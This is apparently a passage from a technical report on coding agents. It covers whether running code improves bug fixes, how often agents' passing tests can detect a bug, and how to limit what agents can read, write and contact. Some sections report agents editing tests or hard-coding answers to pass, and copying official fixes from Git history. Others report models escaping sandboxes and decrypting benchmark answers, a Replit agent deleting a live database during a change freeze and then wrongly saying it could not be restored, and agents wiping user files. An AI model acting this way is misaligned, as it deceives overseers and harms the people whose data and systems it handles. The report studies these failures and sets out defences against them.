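Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, first looked at what agents do without restrictions. They analysed 7,745 public records of attempts at SWE-bench issues, covering four harnesses and twelve models. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per issue. Mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 averaged only 2.0, while OpenHands, another open-source harness, averaged 18.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.

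About 58% of the test runs succeeded, and late runs succeeded more often than early ones. With one combination of harness and model, the success rate rose from 42% in the first third of the attempt to 72% in the last third. Lin and colleagues think agents write better tests as they learn more about the issue. But an early failure can also be useful, because a test meant to reproduce a bug should fail while the bug is still there.

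We can't tell from these records whether running tests helps. Chen and colleagues found that agents ran their newly written tests more often on issues they failed to solve (6.45 times) than on issues they solved (4.82 times). Agents probably keep testing when they are stuck, so the higher count doesn't mean the tests did harm.

### An experiment that took execution away

Lin and colleagues had agents attempt the same issues with different levels of access to code execution. The issues were the first 100 in SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 in SWE-bench Verified. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model from 2024.

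Each agent tried each issue once at each of five levels, which makes 3,000 attempts:

- At the strictest level, the prompt told the agent not to run the project's tests or scripts, and the researchers did not install the packages that the project needs. The agent could still search, read and edit files, and it could run short Python snippets that did not depend on the project.
- At the next two levels, the agent had a budget of one or three points. A test run cost one point and a script 0.3.
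- At the fourth level, the agent could run anything but had to keep the cost in mind.
- At the fifth level, it had no restrictions.

The table compares the strictest level with the unrestricted one. The last two columns show how much the ban changed token and time use.

| Agent and benchmark | Resolved: execution forbidden | Resolved: unrestricted | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 64% | -56% | -48% |
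| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 67% | -62% | -54% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 73% | -14% | -8% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 75% | -1% | 0% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 6% | -26% | -43% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 14% | -68% | -67% |

The ban lowered the resolve rate of the two commercial agents by an average of 1.25 points. None of the six differences was statistically significant.

Despite the ban, Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per issue, and roughly half of these attempts produced a clear pass or fail. To see whether these attempts affected the results, the researchers repeated the 100 Verified issues with the harness blocking test commands. Claude Code then resolved 63%, compared with 67% when unrestricted.

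The results for the two budgets are harder to interpret because the budgets weren't enforced. With a budget of one point, Claude Code still attempted more than six test runs per issue. OpenCode did best with this budget, resolving 14% of the Lite issues and 17% of the Verified ones. It attempted 11 to 13 test runs per issue, about as many as with no limit, although Lin and colleagues describe its result as the benefit of a single well-chosen run. Something else in the prompt may have helped, since OpenCode submitted an empty patch much less often with this budget.

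### What running code costs

Claude Code used less than half as many tokens when it could not run the project, and finished in about half the time. Without that restriction, it attempted about nine test runs per issue, and each run's output stayed in the prompt for later calls. Codex attempted only about three, and it used over 400,000 tokens per issue even without running tests, so leaving out test output made little difference to its total.

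Starting the environment can take longer than running tools in it. *AgentCgroup* (2026) breaks down the time agents spent on 144 software tasks. On average, the model's own work took 40% to 45% of the total, starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48%, and running tools took 13% to 24%. The share spent on tools varied widely between tasks, from 0% to 86% of the time excluding start-up.

Someone also has to build the environment. *SWE-World* (2026) distinguishes between a workspace where an agent can browse and edit files, which can be the same for every project, and one that can run a particular project. The second kind usually needs its own Docker image, a package of the project's dependencies from which containers start. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps: building the image, resolving dependency conflicts, finding the relevant tests, and writing scripts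 that run them and read the results. Automated systems complete these steps for only some projects, and many private or old projects have no reliable setup or useful tests.

A developer whose computer already runs the project avoids almost all of this cost. But for a company that wants agents to work on thousands of projects, it could be the largest cost of letting them run code.

### Why the agents could manage without it

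Lin and colleagues found that the agents rarely needed to run anything to find the right file. When a commercial agent solved an issue both with and without execution, it edited at least one correct file over 95% of the time either way. The issues that the agents failed are more informative, because a patch can hardly pass without changing the right file. On those issues, Claude Code found a correct file 85.7% of the time with execution and 84.5% without, and Codex found one 90.9% of the time with execution and 89.1% without.

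Before its first edit, Claude Code often ran code to reproduce the bug, but only 49% of these runs gave it a useful clue, such as a stack trace pointing to the faulty code. Many of the others failed because of a missing module or another environment problem.

The commercial agents made only one edit in 54% to 66% of cases, whether or not they could run code. If that edit is correct, running tests can only confirm it.

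When the first edit was wrong, the agents' own checks often failed to reveal it, and an agent whose tests pass has little reason to keep looking for a mistake. Among the failed issues where the agent had tested its patch, at least one of its checks had passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex. The exact shares are uncertain because the paper counts 84 such failures for Claude Code in this analysis but only 58 elsewhere.

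Some of these patches may have been correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an issue whose hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails, and the agent could not learn the expected name by running its own tests.

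Running code may also help more in a well-prepared environment than the experiment suggests. After the first edit, 15% to 18% of Claude Code's test runs and about a third of Codex's failed because of the environment rather than the code.

### Could execution still make a difference?

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. To show that two conditions are practically the same, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. Lin and colleagues chose a margin of five points. Only one of the six comparisons, Codex on Verified, passed. The other five had too few issues to show whether the difference was within that margin.

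Combining the commercial agents' results gives a somewhat more precise estimate. They made 400 pairs of attempts, one with execution and one without. In 21 pairs only the attempt with execution succeeded, and in 16 only the one without. The difference is (21 − 16) / 400, or 1.25 percentage points in favour of running code, with a standard error of roughly √37 / 400, or 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of the ban to about 4 points in favour of running code. It should probably be wider, because both agents worked on the same issues. For Claude Code alone, the interval calculated the same way includes a benefit of up to 7 points.

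With OpenCode included, execution helped in 29 cases and hurt in 24. Lin and colleagues conclude that execution is about as likely to mislead an agent as to help it. The data can't establish this, because each agent tried each issue only once at each level. Outcomes differed in 53 of 600 pairs, or about 9%. Magnuson and colleagues found a larger difference, 12% to 16%, between two identical runs of their shell agent. Most or all of the 53 differences could therefore be due to chance.

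The same problem affects the results for complicated bugs. On issues where the official fix had at least four separate changes, Claude Code resolved 23% with execution and 46% without it. Lin and colleagues say this refutes the idea that execution helps most when a fix changes many parts of the code. But there were only 13 such issues, so the gap is three issues.

Memorised fixes could also make execution look less useful than it is. OpenAI gave a version of GPT-5.2 the number of one Django issue and part of a sentence from its description, and the model produced the exact code change. Lin and colleagues tried to rule out memorisation by comparing the patches that each agent wrote with and without execution. The two patches were identical in only 24% of pairs for Claude Code and 1% for Codex. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, but a model could remember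 what the fix does and write it differently each time.

Lin and colleagues also point out that OpenCode's model finished training before SWE-bench Verified came out. This is weak evidence, since the issues in Verified were public before it was released. OpenCode also solved so few issues that any effect of execution would have been hard to see.

Even if the result is right, it applies only to a ban on running the project. An agent that can run plain Python can still check that `round(2.5)` gives 2, and the experiment is little evidence of how useful such short probes are. The commercial models also date from 2025. Newer ones may be better at reading code, which would make execution less useful, or better at choosing what to run, which would make it more useful.

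### Larger losses in a bare environment

Zeng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with four models, including the newer GPT-5.4. They used SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. The agent worked either in a container prepared for the project or with the same files in a minimal Linux system that lacked the project's dependencies and test runner.

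The share of issues the models resolved was 7.1 points lower on average in the bare system. The largest drop was 13.9 points. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four models, dropped only 3.0 to 4.0 points on each benchmark.

These losses are larger than those in Lin and colleagues' experiment, possibly because the two teams removed execution differently. Lin and colleagues told the agents that the dependencies were missing and that they should not run tests. The agents in the bare system could run any command, so they may have wasted steps trying to get the project to work. The difference could also come from the models or the benchmarks.

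A model's training also affects how much worse it does in the bare system. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on successful attempts at other issues. The original model lost 6.2 points on average when it had to work in the bare system. A copy trained on attempts from the bare system lost 7.1, and a copy trained on attempts from full environments lost 9.4. Training on attempts from full environments therefore seems to have made this model depend on them more. Similarly, the small agents in the knapsack experiment did best in the runtime they had trained in.

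A milder restriction had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues told two models not to write new test files, but let them run existing tests and short commands. Across the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer issues and used 49% fewer input tokens, while DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer and used 33% fewer. Neither loss was statistically significant. Asking two other models to write more tests did not help. GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues with or without the request, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 5 fewer with it.

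These results suggest that running code helps with ordinary bug fixes, but only by a few percentage points for the strongest models. Whether that gain justifies the extra tokens depends on the consequences of a failed repair. If a person has to spend an hour on every bug the agent fails to fix, fixing three more bugs in every hundred could easily justify using twice as many tokens.

### Machine-learning engineering, where access matters more

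Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, studied a different kind of work. Their main benchmark, MLE-bench, consists of past Kaggle competitions. The agent receives a dataset, such as photographs of diseased plants, and has to build and train a model that predicts accurately on new data. The benchmark compares the agent's score with those of the people who entered the competition.

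The researchers tested two ways of working on 29 of these tasks, with a limit of six hours per attempt:

- In the chat setup, the model received the task and an automatic summary of the data, and wrote a complete program in one response. The harness ran the program. If it failed, the model got the error message and wrote a corrected version, until one produced a valid set of predictions.
- In the agent setup, the model worked in a directory with the data and could read files and run commands itself. It could try out parts of its program in short test runs before starting the main one.

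Direct access had by far the largest effect of anything the researchers tested. It greatly improved results for the two strongest models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and also helped the smaller Gemma 4 31B. By comparison, average results for four strategies of searching for better solutions differed by less than three percentile points on the human leaderboard.

The harness ran the model's code in both setups, but in the chat setup the feedback mostly showed whether the program had crashed. With direct access, the model could inspect the data, check how long training would take, and compare two ideas on a small sample. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from running code and how much from reading the data files.

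How the agents spent their time is stronger evidence that the measurements themselves matter. When Brilliantov and colleagues gave an agent a single 24-hour session, it typically built one working program, then spent the rest of the session changing it and measuring the result. With GLM 5.2, the single long session won medals in 59% of the competitions, about 12 percentage points more than a series of independent six-hour sessions.

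Part of the advantage may come from more consistent measurements. An agent can't see the competition's hidden scores, so it sets aside some of its training data, tests its models on that, and submits the one that does best. In the independent sessions, the agent set aside different data in each attempt, which made the scores hard to compare. Choosing by these scores lowered the result by 6.8 percentile points compared with always picking the submission with the best hidden score. In the single long session, the loss was only 1.9 points. The researchers consider this explanation plausible but did not test it directly.

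The costs also differ from those of fixing bugs. A 24-hour session with GLM 5.2 used about $12 of tokens, while renting the graphics processor for a day costs between $24 and $85. Most of the money therefore goes on running code, but the agent can't skip the training runs because without them it would have no predictions to submit.

### What an agent can read and what it has to measure

The simplest explanation for the contrast is that one kind of task can be solved by reading the code, while the other requires running it. If page two of a shop's catalogue starts with product 12 instead of 11, the mistake is in the source code, and a good enough reader can find it there. But an agent can't tell which of two models recognises plant diseases better just by reading their code, because the answer depends on thousands of photographs and on what happens during hours of training. It has to run both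 models and compare their scores.

Some software tasks, like machine learning, are hard to do without running the code. Lin and colleagues mention making a program faster, which usually requires measuring where it spends its time, and finding security flaws that only appear while the program runs. Other examples might be bugs that depend on the contents of a customer's database or appear only when two processes write to a file at the same time. SWE-bench is a poor guide to these tasks because its issues come with a written description and most can be fixed with a small change to the code.

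The two kinds of tasks also differ in how well the agent can check its work. A score on data the agent has set aside is usually a fair estimate of the hidden score, and it shows whether each change helped. An agent fixing a bug has to guess what the hidden tests will check, and its own tests may pass on a wrong patch. With better checks, running code might therefore help more with bug fixing than these experiments suggest.

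Nobody has yet tested either explanation by varying only the type of task. The studies used different models, harnesses and restrictions, and the machine-learning study never completely removed execution.

Someone still has to run the project's tests before accepting a patch. The resolve rate measures how often patches are correct, but a developer who receives a patch doesn't know whether it is one of the correct ones. Running the tests only once, after the agent has finished, would keep most of the savings in tokens but would still require building an environment.

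## What does a passing test prove?

A passing test proves that the code gave the expected results for the inputs in the test. It is evidence that a bug is gone only if the same test fails on code that still has the bug. Many of the checks coding agents rely on don't meet this condition. In one large experiment, 46% of an agent's passing checks would also have passed on the faulty code. Even a test that detects the bug may pass on a wrong fix or fail on a correct one.

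### Fail-to-pass tests

In the rounding example, the faulty billing function turned 2.5 hours into 2, and the fix made it round halves up. An agent could check the fix in several ways:

| Test | Faulty function | Fixed function |
|---|---|---|
| The result for 2.5 is an integer | Passes | Passes |
| 3.5 becomes 4 | Passes | Passes |
| 2.5 becomes 3 | Fails | Passes |

The test that 2.5 becomes 3 is the only one that fails on the faulty code and passes on the corrected code, as the fail-to-pass tests in SWE-bench do. The other two tests would have passed even if the agent had changed nothing. They are still worth running because they could catch a fix that breaks something else, such as one that returns text instead of a number.

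A test can also fail on the old code for the wrong reason. Suppose the agent's fix adds a helper function, and the test imports it. On the old code, the helper doesn't exist, so the test stops with an import error before it checks the rounding.

A genuine fail-to-pass test still covers only the inputs it contains. This function passes the test for 2.5 but turns 4.5 hours into 4:

```python
def to_whole(x):
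    if x == 2.5:
        return 3
    return round(x)
```

### How many of an agent's checks could detect the bug

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how often an agent's passing checks were related to the bug. They ran GPT-5.6-sol on 110 issues, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-rebench, a collection of issues filed after the model's training data ended. They planned six runs per issue, and 643 of the 660 finished.

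Whenever the agent ran a check after its first edit to the program, the harness saved the state of the files. The researchers then separated the agent's test code from its changes to the program and ran the test code on three versions: the original faulty code, the agent's code at the time of the check, and the developers' fix.

The agent ran 3,730 checks. Of these, 797 did not pass when the agent ran them, 370 could not run properly on one of the other versions, and 15 gave inconsistent results. That left 2,548 passing checks to compare.

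The rounding function can illustrate the four types that Xu and Wu distinguish. Suppose the developers' fix rounds halves away from zero, and the agent wrote `math.floor(x + 0.5)`. Both turn 2.5 into 3, but for negative halves such as -3.5, the developers' version gives -4 and the agent's gives -3. The agent's code passes every check in the table.

| What the check does | On the faulty code | On the developers' fix | Example | Share of the 2,548 |
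|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the bug | Fails | Passes | 2.5 becomes 3 | 39.5% |
| Fits only the agent's patch | Fails | Fails | -3.5 becomes -3 | 14.5% |
| Shows only that old behaviour still works | Passes | Passes | 3.5 becomes 4 | 44.8% |
| Misleads | Passes | Fails | -2.5 becomes -2 | 1.2% |

The last two types make up the 46.0% that could not single out the bug. When the agent worked without extra messages, 72.9% of runs had at least one check that failed on the faulty code and passed on the agent's version. But 23.8% ended with a submitted patch and passing checks, none of which could have detected the bug. This may help explain why so many of the failed repairs in Lin and colleagues' experiment had passed the agent's own tests.

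An agent should run the project's existing tests, and those normally pass on the faulty code, so the 46% does not measure wasted effort. The figure could also be too high for the whole repair, because Xu and Wu did not count checks made before the first edit, which is when a careful agent would reproduce the bug.

The checks also included probes, which print a value for the model to read. If a probe counted as passing whenever it ran without an error, some of the 46% would still be informative. For example, a probe of `to_whole(2.5)` runs without an error on both versions of the function but prints 2 on one and 3 on the other.

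Better checks tended to accompany better patches. Xu and Wu built a statistical model to predict which runs would resolve the issue. Using only background facts about the task, the model scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding information about the checks raised the score to 0.69. But good checks may not have caused the better results, since a bug that is easy to test may also be easy to fix.

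### Telling the agent that its test also passes on the faulty code

Xu and Wu then tested whether agents would do better if they knew which of their checks were uninformative. They ran every issue twice in each of three conditions. In the first, the agent received no extra messages. In the second, after a check passed, the agent got a general reminder that a passing check may cover only part of the issue. In the third, the harness immediately ran the same check on the faulty code and reported the result to the agent.

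| Share of runs | No message | General reminder | Result on the faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended with passing checks, none of which could detect the bug | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Had at least one check that failed on the faulty code | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Resolved the issue | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

The specific result cut poorly supported endings by 7.8 percentage points compared with the reminder (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). Before the experiment, Xu and Wu had chosen 10 points as the smallest effect that would matter in practice, because a change of that size would affect which patches a developer accepts. The feedback very probably helped, but its effect may be smaller than that threshold. The extra checks added a median of 11 seconds per run.

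Better checks did not noticeably increase the number of correct patches. But the confidence interval for the change in resolve rate runs from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 4.7, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. In some runs, the agent may have written a better test that confirmed an already correct patch, which would still give a reviewer a reason to trust the patch.

The researchers repeated the experiment on 20 of the issues with a second model, GPT-5.6-terra. Without any extra messages, it ended 40.5% of its runs with passing checks, none of which could detect the bug, compared with 18.9% for GPT-5.6-sol on the same issues. The general reminder reduced that share by 7.5 points. Adding the result on the faulty code had no detectable further benefit, but with only 20 issues, the data are compatible with anything from a further 16-point reduction to a 21-point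 increase.

Xu and Wu suggest that the reminder is cheaper and works more widely. The evidence is thin, since the reminder's effect with GPT-5.6-sol was only 3.2 points and not statistically significant. Changing the harness may be more promising. When GPT-5.6-sol had to submit a plan first and complete a verification phase before finishing, only 8.3% of runs on the 20 issues ended with passing checks but none that could detect the bug.

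### Do agents that write more tests fix more bugs?

The number of tests an agent writes is a poor guide to how many issues it resolves. Chen and colleagues found almost no connection between the two in the six models they studied:

| Model | Issues for which it wrote a test file | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
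| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

These models differ in many ways besides testing, so the table can't show what would happen if one of them wrote more tests. The runs in which the researchers asked for more tests or for none are better evidence, and in those the number of resolved issues did not change significantly.

GPT-5.2 resolved the same number of issues with either prompt, but the outcome changed on 54 issues, about 11% of the total. Of these, 27 went from failed to resolved and 27 from resolved to failed. Magnuson and colleagues found slightly more change between identical runs of their shell agent, so chance could account for all of the difference here.

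The effect may be weak partly because many of the tests could not detect the bug. Between 15% and 20% of the assertions in the agents' test files only checked basic properties, such as whether a result existed or had the right type. Such checks often pass both before and after a fix. Xu and Wu also cite research showing that tests written after seeing faulty code detect fewer faults than tests written independently. A model that has just read the faulty function may copy the function's behaviour into the test as the expected result.

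More than half of the assertions required one exact value. Such assertions can detect a bug precisely, but they can also reject a correct patch if the agent's expected value is wrong.

### Tests that reject correct patches

A fail-to-pass test accepts one particular fix, usually the developers' own. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether tests written by agents also judge other patches correctly. They collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 issues. The official tests accepted 27,749 and rejected the other 54,830. Agents then wrote new tests for each issue, and the researchers ran those tests on the faulty code, the developers' fix and every collected patch.

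The table shows the results for four of the models. In the "bug reproduced" column, a success means the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix. The last column shows the share of issues for which the tests did this and also judged every patch correctly.

| Model | Bug reproduced | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
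| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column is a very strict measure, because one misjudged patch was enough to fail and each issue had an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong patches. Lu and colleagues had also removed the issues whose bugs were easy to reproduce. An agent in ordinary work only has to judge its own few attempts, so 9.2% greatly understates how often its tests would give the right answer.

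The low acceptance of correct patches is more worrying. GPT-5.6-sol's tests accepted only about half of them, so an agent that relied on such tests could easily discard a good fix. The low acceptance also makes the high rejection rates less impressive, since a test that always failed would also reject every wrong patch.

One of the issues concerned Caddy, a web server that failed to start if a global setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix. But unlike the official tests, it didn't check the order of the addresses, so it accepted some patches that they reject. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, which the official tests don't. Overall, it rejected 66.2% of the wrong patches and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

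The issue did not specify either behaviour, so the agent had to guess, and so did the agents that wrote the patches. Some disagreements between the agents' tests and the official ones therefore come from vague issues rather than bad tests.

Models can learn to write better tests. Lu and colleagues trained a small open model on examples of test writing, chosen for how well the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. The share of issues with no mistakes rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, and the model's average resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.5% to 71.8%. But the comparison model had much less training data, so some of the gain may come from extra training rather than from learning to test.

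### Official tests miss errors too

A patch that passes a benchmark's hidden tests can still be wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified, which strengthened the tests for about half of its issues. They then retested 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all written by the 30 highest-ranked agents. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of these patches, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

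One example is an issue requesting a change to how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program, which needs the password as text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if the password were set as a number. The developers' fix handles this case, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention it. Some people might therefore call these patches incomplete rather than wrong, and the true share of bad patches could be lower than 19.8%.

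SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark that OpenAI recommended in February 2026, has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some have tests that require details not stated in the task, and others have tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers found the second problem in 9.4% of the tasks. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

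### Passing without solving the task

An agent can also satisfy a check without doing the work the check is meant to measure. It can edit or delete the failing test, or write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer, like the function with a special case for 2.5. It can also find the official solution in its environment and copy it.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models edit tests or write special cases to pass them. It changed the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task description, and told the models to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong. No solution that followed the description could pass, so every pass meant that the model had taken a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value had been changed, but only 2.9% of similar tasks based on short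 programming problems.

Newer models may do this less often. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of impossible short problems and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8%. On a set of 60 tasks, adding one sentence that told Sonnet not to write special cases cut its passes from 22 to 1.

Several countermeasures work, but each has gaps:

- **Restoring the tests before grading.** Magnuson and colleagues put the original test files back before they graded a patch, so editing them achieved nothing. Making the files read-only has much the same effect. Neither prevents special cases in the program itself.
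- **Hiding the tests.** In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, this reduced shortcuts to almost zero. It also lowered the models' scores on the normal, solvable tasks, because the agents lost useful feedback. A compromise is to show the agent some tests and keep others back. *SpecBench* uses the difference between the two pass rates to measure the problem, and found that it grows as tasks become more complex.
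- **Giving the agent a way to stop.** When models could flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's rate on a set of tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

An agent can sometimes pass a test by copying the original fix. Benchmark tasks usually come from bugs that developers fixed long ago, and the agent's copy of the project may still contain the later commits (saved changes) that fixed them. The agent can find these with an ordinary Git command. This differs from contamination because the model doesn't need to have seen the fix in training.

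An agent that reads the history isn't necessarily trying to cheat. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out that a developer investigating the same bug would read it too. Reusing an existing fix is sensible in everyday work, but in a benchmark it means the score no longer measures the ability to repair code.

Benchmark designers can prevent this by deleting all history after the task's starting point. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, this cut the share of GPT-5.4's attempts flagged for such leaks from 28.3% to 1.1%. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared eight models on 300 issues before and after the same change. None scored higher afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8 percentage points lower. Older results from benchmarks with an intact history may therefore be too high.

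### A procedure for checking a fix

A developer can ask an agent to follow these steps, or use them to check its work:

1. **Reproduce the bug in a test.** Take the input from the bug report and the expected result from the report or the project's rules, not from what the code currently returns. For the billing function, the test is that 2.5 becomes 3.
2. **Run the test and confirm that it fails.** The message should be that the function returned 2 instead of 3. An import error or a missing file means that the test needs repair.
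3. **Fix the code** without changing the test.
4. **Run the same test again and confirm that it passes.** Then try related inputs that the agent did not use while writing the fix. If 4.5 becomes 5, the function doesn't just contain a special case for 2.5.
5. **Run the project's older tests in a new process,** to find out whether the fix has broken anything else.

Programmers call the first four steps "red/green" test-driven development, after the colours test runners often use for failing and passing tests. Willison writes in *Red/green TDD* that good models understand this phrase as shorthand for the whole sequence. He warns that skipping the second step risks a test that already passes and so never checks the new code.

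If the agent wrote its test after the fix, it can still make the comparison by temporarily bringing back the old code. In a project that uses Git, where the fix is not yet committed and changed only `billing.py`, the commands are:

```
git stash push -- billing.py   # bring back the faulty version
pytest test_billing.py         # the new test should fail
git stash pop                  # restore the fix
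pytest                         # all tests should pass
```

Each `pytest` command starts a new process, so stale code in a live interpreter can't affect the result.

Running all the older tests can take a long time in a large project, and their output can fill the model's context. An agent can run a few relevant ones while it works and save the full set for the end. In *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) built a tool that picks existing tests likely to run the code involved in an issue. With these tests, three repair systems resolved 8.0% to 12.9% more issues, at an extra cost of 2 to 5 US cents per issue. The models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer ones may gain less.

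## What should an agent be allowed to read, write and contact?

To check a fix, an agent runs the project's code, and without limits that code can do anything the person who started the agent could do. The limits can be strict for most bug fixes, because the agent has to change files in one project but seldom needs to read the rest of the disk, contact the internet or have a working password. Every exception increases the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has.

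### Users, models and attackers

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes three sources of harm. Users may be malicious, or they may carelessly ask an agent to bypass a check that annoys them or run a destructive command they don't understand. A model can take a harmful action that nobody asked for. An outside attacker can reach the agent through files, tools or the network, using prompt injection or a conventional attack on the software around the model.

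The second source remains even with better models. They make fewer obvious mistakes, but according to Anthropic they are also better at finding ways around restrictions. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and in one case worked out which benchmark they were being tested on and decrypted the answers.

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Nolan (2025) reported the case for Fortune in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. Jason Lemkin, a tech entrepreneur, was testing the agent during a freeze intended to prevent any change to live systems. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it by hand.

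The freeze evidently left the agent's access to the database in place, so it worked only if the model followed it. When questioned, the agent produced an explanation about panicking at empty query results, but a model's account of its own actions is weak evidence of their cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to the incident by automatically separating development databases from production ones, the live databases that customers depend on. This fix works whatever caused the agent's actions.

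The same limit would also have stopped a careless user or an attacker. Training a model to resist attacks is useful but can't give the same assurance. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, about 0.1% of single attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but 5% to 6% succeeded when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

### Files the agent can change

The basic rule is that the agent can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the developer's home directory, which holds a user's personal files, for a temporary backup and wiped it. If the agent had been able to write only to one project, the command would have failed outside that project.

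Claude Code's sandbox follows this rule, but users have to turn it on. Shell commands can then write to the current directory, a temporary directory and any other folders the user adds.

Links between folders can defeat the rule if the harness doesn't check where they lead. Suppose the project folder `/home/ana/shop` contains a link named `assets` that points to `/home/ana/photos`. A harness that only checks whether a path starts with `/home/ana/shop` would accept a request to delete `/home/ana/shop/assets/june`. The operating system would then follow the link and delete `/home/ana/photos/june`. To prevent this, the harness has to work out the path's real location before comparing it with the permitted folder. Anthropic gives the same advice based on its work on Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office tasks.

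SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment containing junctions, which are Windows links to other folders. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live files, and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. Checking each path's real location would have prevented this, provided the live files were outside the area where the agent could write.

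The agent also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that nobody could recover the file history. Even perfect path checks don't remove this risk, because an agent that can edit a project can also ruin it. The simplest protection is a copy on another machine where the agent can't write. Cowork offers a mode in which the agent can change files but not delete them. An agent that only reviews code can work with a read-only copy.

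Some files inside the project also need protection because they can cause code to run outside the sandbox. Git hooks, for example, are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain points, such as before each commit. If a sandboxed agent could write a hook, the developer's next commit would run it outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. Anthropic therefore blocks sandboxed commands from writing to Git hooks, Claude Code's own settings, shell startup files and the settings folders of some code editors, even inside the project folder.

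Limits on what an agent may read, write and contact can't give complete protection, because the developer will eventually run the program, including whatever the agent added, outside the sandbox. Someone should read the diff first.

### Files the agent can read

A developer's home directory often contains passwords and keys for other systems, such as the SSH keys used to log in to servers. An agent doesn't need them to fix a bug, so it should not be able to read them.

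Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Even when switched on, it lets commands read almost the entire computer, including credential files, unless the user blocks access. Apache Magpie is a framework for agents that help maintain open-source projects, and some of its users handle reports of security flaws that are not yet public. Its *Secure agent setup* instead blocks the whole home directory and then reopens a few named places, such as the project, Git's settings and the caches of development tools.

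Magpie's approach needs more work at first, but its mistakes are easier to notice. If a developer forgets to permit a file that the agent needs, a command fails with an error. Forgetting to block a secret causes no error, so the mistake can go unnoticed until somebody steals the secret.

Projects can contain secrets too. Many web applications read their database password and payment keys from a file called `.env` in the project folder. Magpie blocks the agent from reading these files. The developer can also replace the real file with one that contains only test values, which keeps the application working.

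Claude Code's sandbox, like Codex's, covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files follows separate permission rules, so it can still open a file that a user has blocked only in the sandbox's read settings. Magpie therefore blocks the most sensitive folders in both the sandbox settings and the permission rules. Another solution is to run the whole agent, including its file tools, inside a container or virtual machine.

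In *Designing agentic loops*, Willison (2025) prefers to run agents on somebody else's computer, such as GitHub Codespaces, which provides temporary development machines in the cloud. This keeps the developer's own files out of reach, but an attacker could still steal the code on that machine or push bad code to the connected repository.

### Why the network should start closed

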